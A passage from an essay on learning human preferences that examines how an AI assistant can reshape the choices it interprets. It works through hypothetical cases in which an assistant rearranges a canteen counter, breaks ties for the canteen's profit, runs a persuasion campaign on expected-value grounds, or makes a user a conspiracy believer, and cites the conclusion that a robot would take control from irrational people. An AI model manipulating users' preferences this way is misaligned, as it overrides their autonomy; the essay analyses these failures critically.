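Another problem with averaging is that the models may not share a scale, because a person's choices don't fix the unit of their utilities. If we divide the tenth model's ratings by 100, it ranks all meals and gambles as before, but the strange meal's average falls to 2.8 while the familiar meal's is 6.3. Steiner lists how to compare preferences across models as an open problem. Anyone who is unsure which of ten utility functions is true faces the same problem. The more important difference is that if one model is true, further evidence may reveal which, and the assistant can then stop being cautious, whereas if all ten remain acceptable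 given all the evidence, the disagreement will never go away.

Some cautious rules give bad results. Suppose nine models rate a meal at 7 and the tenth rates it at 1,000. No model rates it below the familiar meal and one rates it far above, but subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives −191.6, so the assistant would reject it. Using the lowest rating avoids this result, but then one low rating can rule out a meal that the other nine models rate at 9. The median avoids that problem but ignores how low the tenth rating is, which could matter if that rating reflects an allergy.

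### Preferences about how to be modeled

Steiner chooses among these rules by appealing to what he calls meta-preferences, rather than on mathematical grounds. He thinks an AI should learn how people want it to model them, which of their preferences they endorse, and how they want it to settle conflicts. He also relies heavily on meta-preferences elsewhere in *Reducing Goodhart*. Steiner remarks that when he looked for cases of Goodhart's law that weren't obvious, he could often deal with them by appealing to meta-preferences.

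One of his examples shows why the rule about split interpretations needs something like this. An AI faces many moral questions on which people's intuitions are evenly balanced, and it always picks the answer that leads to the most paperclips. If the admissible interpretations split on every question, none of its answers is definitely wrong, but the AI is clearly doing something bad.

Mara's assistant could do the same by serving whichever dish earns the canteen more money whenever two interpretations of her preferences are equally good. We can still fault the assistant under the rule if we apply it to the policy as well as to each lunch. On any admissible interpretation, Mara presumably doesn't want her meals chosen to increase someone else's profits. This is a meta-preference in Steiner's sense, because it is about how others should resolve her uncertain preferences.

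Armstrong gives meta-preferences a more definite role. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes his proposal for an AI that would collect simple preferences of the form "A is better than B", each with the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI would sort these by level, with preferences about other preferences higher up, and combine them from the top down, revising its procedure after each level, until it had a single utility function. Steiner says that many of his own ideas come from Armstrong, including the idea that human preferences are underdefined and that we can pick a way of completing them that seems good to us. But Steiner wants to work with models of preferences that aren't utility functions, and is more interested in finding ways to learn the whole structure of people's models than in building imperfect ones now. The reader who pointed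 out that every option may be unfamiliar suggests that Armstrong wants a utility function because an agent that maximizes one has no reason, on reflection, to change its goals.

Steiner admits that learning meta-preferences has many unsolved problems. It is easy to get a language model to state how someone wants to be modeled, but much harder to get it to change its own model of the person in response. Like other preferences, meta-preferences are limited in scope and conflict with each other, and an AI has to infer them from the same words and actions it uses to infer the others. If two interpretations of Mara tie, they may also differ on how she would want the tie broken.

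## What if the AI changes the behavior it is interpreting?

So far, Mara's assistant has interpreted her choices without affecting them. Suppose it also arranges the counter. Engineers fitted its reward model to the 50 lunches where cake came first, so the model scores cake above fruit. The assistant therefore puts cake first every day to keep the higher-scoring dish within reach. Mara then takes cake at about 60 of every 100 lunches, and the model fits the new record as well as it fit the old one.

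Although the assistant has changed the record, Mara would still take fruit 96% of the time if it came first, so an interpretationist can still say that the model is wrong. This is harder to say if years of eating cake give her a taste for it and she starts taking it wherever it is placed. The best interpretation is then that she prefers cake, so the assistant has made its own model correct.

### Choosing makes people more consistent

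Even an observer who only asks questions may change the answers. In his 1971 talk *Psychology as Philosophy*, Davidson describes an experiment he ran with Merrill Carlsmith. People chose between every pair in a small set of options, then faced the same pairs again in several later sessions. The options were complicated enough to hide the repetition, so nobody could remember their earlier choices. The experimenters held back payments until the end so that people couldn't learn from the rewards.

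Davidson and Carlsmith looked for inconsistencies, such as choosing a over b, b over c, and c over a. These became rarer, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. Davidson concluded that merely making choices alters future choices. Ramsey's method of working out beliefs and desires from choices assumes that both stay fixed during the measurement, so Davidson thought the method couldn't predict people accurately even under the most careful conditions.

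But Davidson also pooled each person's choices from all the sessions and assumed that the person really preferred whichever option in a pair they had chosen more often. Almost all the inconsistencies disappeared, which suggested to him that people had consistent values from the start and got better at acting on them. He couldn't construct a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

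The pooled result is weaker evidence than it looks, because pooled choices can be perfectly consistent even if a person began with no preferences. Suppose someone has no preferences among fruit, cake and soup, and chooses at random in the first two of six sessions. In the other four, she always chooses fruit over cake and soup, and cake over soup. The majority choice for every pair will fit that order whatever she chose at first. It would be more informative to know whether people's early choices already favored the order they ended up with.

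Suppes, who had once run experiments on decision making with Davidson, remarks in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985) that Davidson describes this experiment only casually, despite a very large literature on whether preferences are consistent in this way. Suppes also points out that measurement disturbs quantum systems, so the problem isn't peculiar to psychology.

*Testing Transitivity*, a later study of repeated choices, uses models that separate slips from real changes of preference. If preferences drift, people should reverse their earlier choices more often when the gap between two sessions is longer. If people only make slips, the length of the gap should not matter. Fourteen participants showed evidence of real change. The study also found that repeated choices did not behave like independent draws with fixed odds, contrary to what some earlier researchers had assumed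 when they analyzed how often people chose each option.

People may also try to be consistent when they have no settled values to be consistent with. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, discuss experiments in which people pay to avoid pain. People reliably pay more to avoid the worse of two pains, but the amounts depend heavily on how much money they have and which pains are on offer. Someone might pay 20p to avoid a pain and, a few minutes later, 40p to avoid the same one. On one interpretation, people have almost no idea how to convert pain into money but want their answers to be consistent.

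Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on how choosing an option can make people value it more, most often when their original preferences are weak or uncertain. Questions are therefore most likely to change people's preferences when several interpretations fit the evidence equally well. If nothing settles whether Mara prefers soup to bread, a few rounds of questions might give her a preference, and a model fitted to her answers would then be right about her. That seems harmless with soup, but an AI that chose the questions could also influence which preference she forms.

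### Learning values and defining them

Armstrong begins *Learning values, or defining them?* by asking whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Nobody has searched space well enough to be certain about the teapot, but the question has an answer, and searching doesn't change it. We already know everything relevant about the match. Maradona scored one of Argentina's goals with his hand, the referee allowed it, and Argentina went through. Whether this was a proper victory depends on whether we go by the official result or the rules of the game.

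Armstrong thinks most methods for learning human values are proposals for defining them. If we define winning a football match by the official result, a team can win by breaking the rules where the referee can't see. Similarly, if engineers define Mara's preferences as whatever their procedure infers from her latest choices, an AI can succeed by changing those choices. An interpretationist can accept this comparison and still reject the engineers' definition, because Mara's latest choices are only part of the evidence.

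In an appendix to their paper on simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann try to say when an AI has overridden someone's preferences. A person's policy includes what they would do after propaganda, drugs or forced brain surgery. Suppose Mara takes fruit whenever the canteen has it, but the assistant could run a campaign that would make her take whichever dish the canteen has most of. At least three readings fit everything she would do:

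- She wants fruit without the campaign and the most plentiful dish after it, and she acts rationally in both cases.
- Her wants change in the same way, but the campaign also replaces her judgment and happens to make her do exactly what she now wants.
- She wants fruit in both cases, and the campaign makes her act against that preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann define an AI as overriding a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behavior leads to high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best available by that reward function. If the campaign often leaves Mara without her fruit, it overrides her preferences on the third reading but not on the first, so we can't use the definition to decide which reading is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann say that any reasonable prior will make the changed wants very unlikely. That is convincing for brain surgery,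 but less so for a year of good cooking, since people do acquire new tastes.

They also admit that the definition has no natural baseline. If an AI could make Mara perfectly rational but leaves her as she is, that also counts as overriding her. Their mathematics doesn't yet include ideas such as self-determination.

An AI can have a reason to override someone even if it is nearly sure that their wants won't change. Say the canteen has fruit at 80 of the next 100 lunches, and Mara gets one point whenever she eats what she wants. If the assistant leaves her alone, she gets 80 points. After the campaign, she gets 100 points if her wants have changed, because the most plentiful dish is always available. If she still wants fruit, she gets 79.9 on average, because that dish is nearly always fruit when there is any. An assistant that gives the change in her wants a probability of only 1% expects

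0.99 × 79.9 + 0.01 × 100 = 80.1

points from the campaign, so it goes ahead. If Mara sometimes fails to get fruit through her own mistakes, the assistant has a further reason to take over. Armstrong and Mindermann draw the general conclusion that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from anyone irrational.

### Training raters to fit the model

If engineers are wrong about how people compare options, they can change the model, or they can try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests the second approach with a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' experiment. The researchers tried to make volunteers compare clips of driving by a particular rule, either summed reward or regret (how far the driving departed from the best possible). They used three interventions:

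- They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, without telling volunteers to use it.
- They taught volunteers to calculate the quantity and choose by it, with practice and feedback.
- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

In a further experiment, they taught the rule in the delivery game and tested it in a new game about a spaceship. The table shows the share of choices each rule predicted correctly, first for volunteers without the intervention and then for those with it.

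| Intervention | Volunteers per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it, then test in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Every intervention moved people's choices significantly toward summed reward, but only displaying the quantity and teaching the rule within one game moved them significantly toward regret. In most of these experiments, the reward functions fitted to the influenced choices also led to near-perfect driving more often.

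The largest effects come from showing people numbers that engineers wouldn't have outside an experiment. The groups in the other experiments were small, and the researchers discarded 19 of 49 volunteers in the teaching experiment and 33 of 60 in the one that changed the question, for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the teaching experiment, they discarded 9 of 19 from each of the untaught and summed-reward groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may not be comparable. They also asked the taught groups a new question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the lessons.

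The researchers say that they changed how people express their preferences but not the underlying reward function. A better fit can't show this, because the training loss falls whether engineers change the model to match the raters or the raters to match the model. The better driving is stronger evidence that the method helped, but engineers couldn't run the same check on a chatbot, because nobody has set the values in advance.

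In the teaching experiment, the researchers asked volunteers how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 in the group taught regret and 4.2 in the group taught summed reward. Some of the summed-reward group were evidently applying a rule they didn't fully agree with, like Mara judging dishes by the canteen's menu rules, so their answers may not reveal a new preference about driving. If engineers know which rule the raters are following, the training makes the answers easier to interpret, much as agreeing on what a word means makes it easier to understand someone who uses it.

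Training that affected more than the volunteers' answers would change the volunteers themselves. To test for this, researchers could let them drive afterward without asking for comparisons. If those who had learned summed reward began chasing nearby coins and neglecting the destination, the training would have changed them.

### Two bananas, except when the AI gives one

A reader of Steiner's account of competent preferences asked what it means to violate one. Steiner took the worry to be that one could always excuse the AI by reinterpreting the person's preferences. If a man wants two bananas and the AI gives him one, perhaps a better model is that he wants two bananas except when the AI gives him one, because that model more accurately predicts how many he gets. It would then be hard for an AI to violate anyone's preferences.

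Steiner replied that competence depends on how accurately and concisely a model predicts the person, not on how often they get what they want. The model with the exception is longer and predicts the man's reactions badly. Suppose the AI gives him one banana on 30 days and he complains on 24 of them. If wanting two bananas implies an 80% chance of a complaint on each of those days, and wanting one implies 10%, the plain model needs about 22 bits to encode his reactions and the model with the exception needs about 81.

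This answer works as long as the AI doesn't change his reactions. If it teaches him not to complain, and he now complains on only 3 days in 30, the plain model needs about 64 bits and the exception about 14. The man may have come to want one banana, or he may have learned that complaining is useless. To find out, an interpreter would need other evidence, such as how many bananas he takes when the AI isn't there.

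### Which behavior counts

An interpretationist can tie the evidence to a particular time. Davidson notes that a theory like Ramsey's constrains only a person's dispositions to choose at one moment. Mara may then prefer fruit in January and cake in December. If so, a model that ranked cake higher in January was wrong about her at that time, and nothing the assistant does later can change that.

An assistant that knows when she held each preference still has to choose which to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways to choose and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Seeing them is worth −100 to him at first, but once they have made him a believer, each further showing is worth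 100. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it.

| Preferences that count | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Those the person starts with | Pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there. If Bob starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| Those the person ends with | Makes Bob a believer, even if it can act only once |
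| Those the person has at each moment | Makes Bob a believer if it can act at least three times |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves Bob alone, but still pushes Derek into poetry |
| All those the person could come to have | Acts only if every one of them favors it over doing nothing, so it leaves Bob alone |

Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. For example, a child might hate the first piano lesson and love the later ones. So knowing what someone prefers at each time isn't enough to tell education from manipulation.

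An interpreter could ask what Mara would choose if the assistant had never influenced her. But Lewis's standard of fit covers what she would do after any evidence, including a year of propaganda, so an interpreter who wants to set some of that behavior aside needs a reason to prefer some counterfactual situations to others. A world without the AI isn't neutral, because somebody else would arrange the counter there and influence her choice. It also excludes the AI's good influence. If the assistant discovers that the cake contains something Mara is allergic to, what she would have chosen without knowing this is a poor guide to what she wants.

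It may be better to ask how people want to be influenced. Mara might welcome facts about allergies but object to anyone rearranging the counter to change her tastes. Interpreters can ascribe these preferences on the same evidence as any others, before the assistant starts work.

Preferences can also change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Suppose the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up approving of what it did, but her approval is weak evidence that it acted well, because the soothing helped produce that approval.

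Kanwal and Tran propose that alignment should govern how preferences change, and that the changes should be well informed, protected against manipulation and endorsed on reflection. The first condition helps with Alice, because whether the assistant told her the truth about her health doesn't depend on how content she is now. Her original request is also better evidence of how she wanted the assistant to treat her than her later approval is, because she made it before the assistant had influenced her. But if the assistant held her to that request forever, she could never change her mind for good reasons, such as learning that her doctor had been mistaken.
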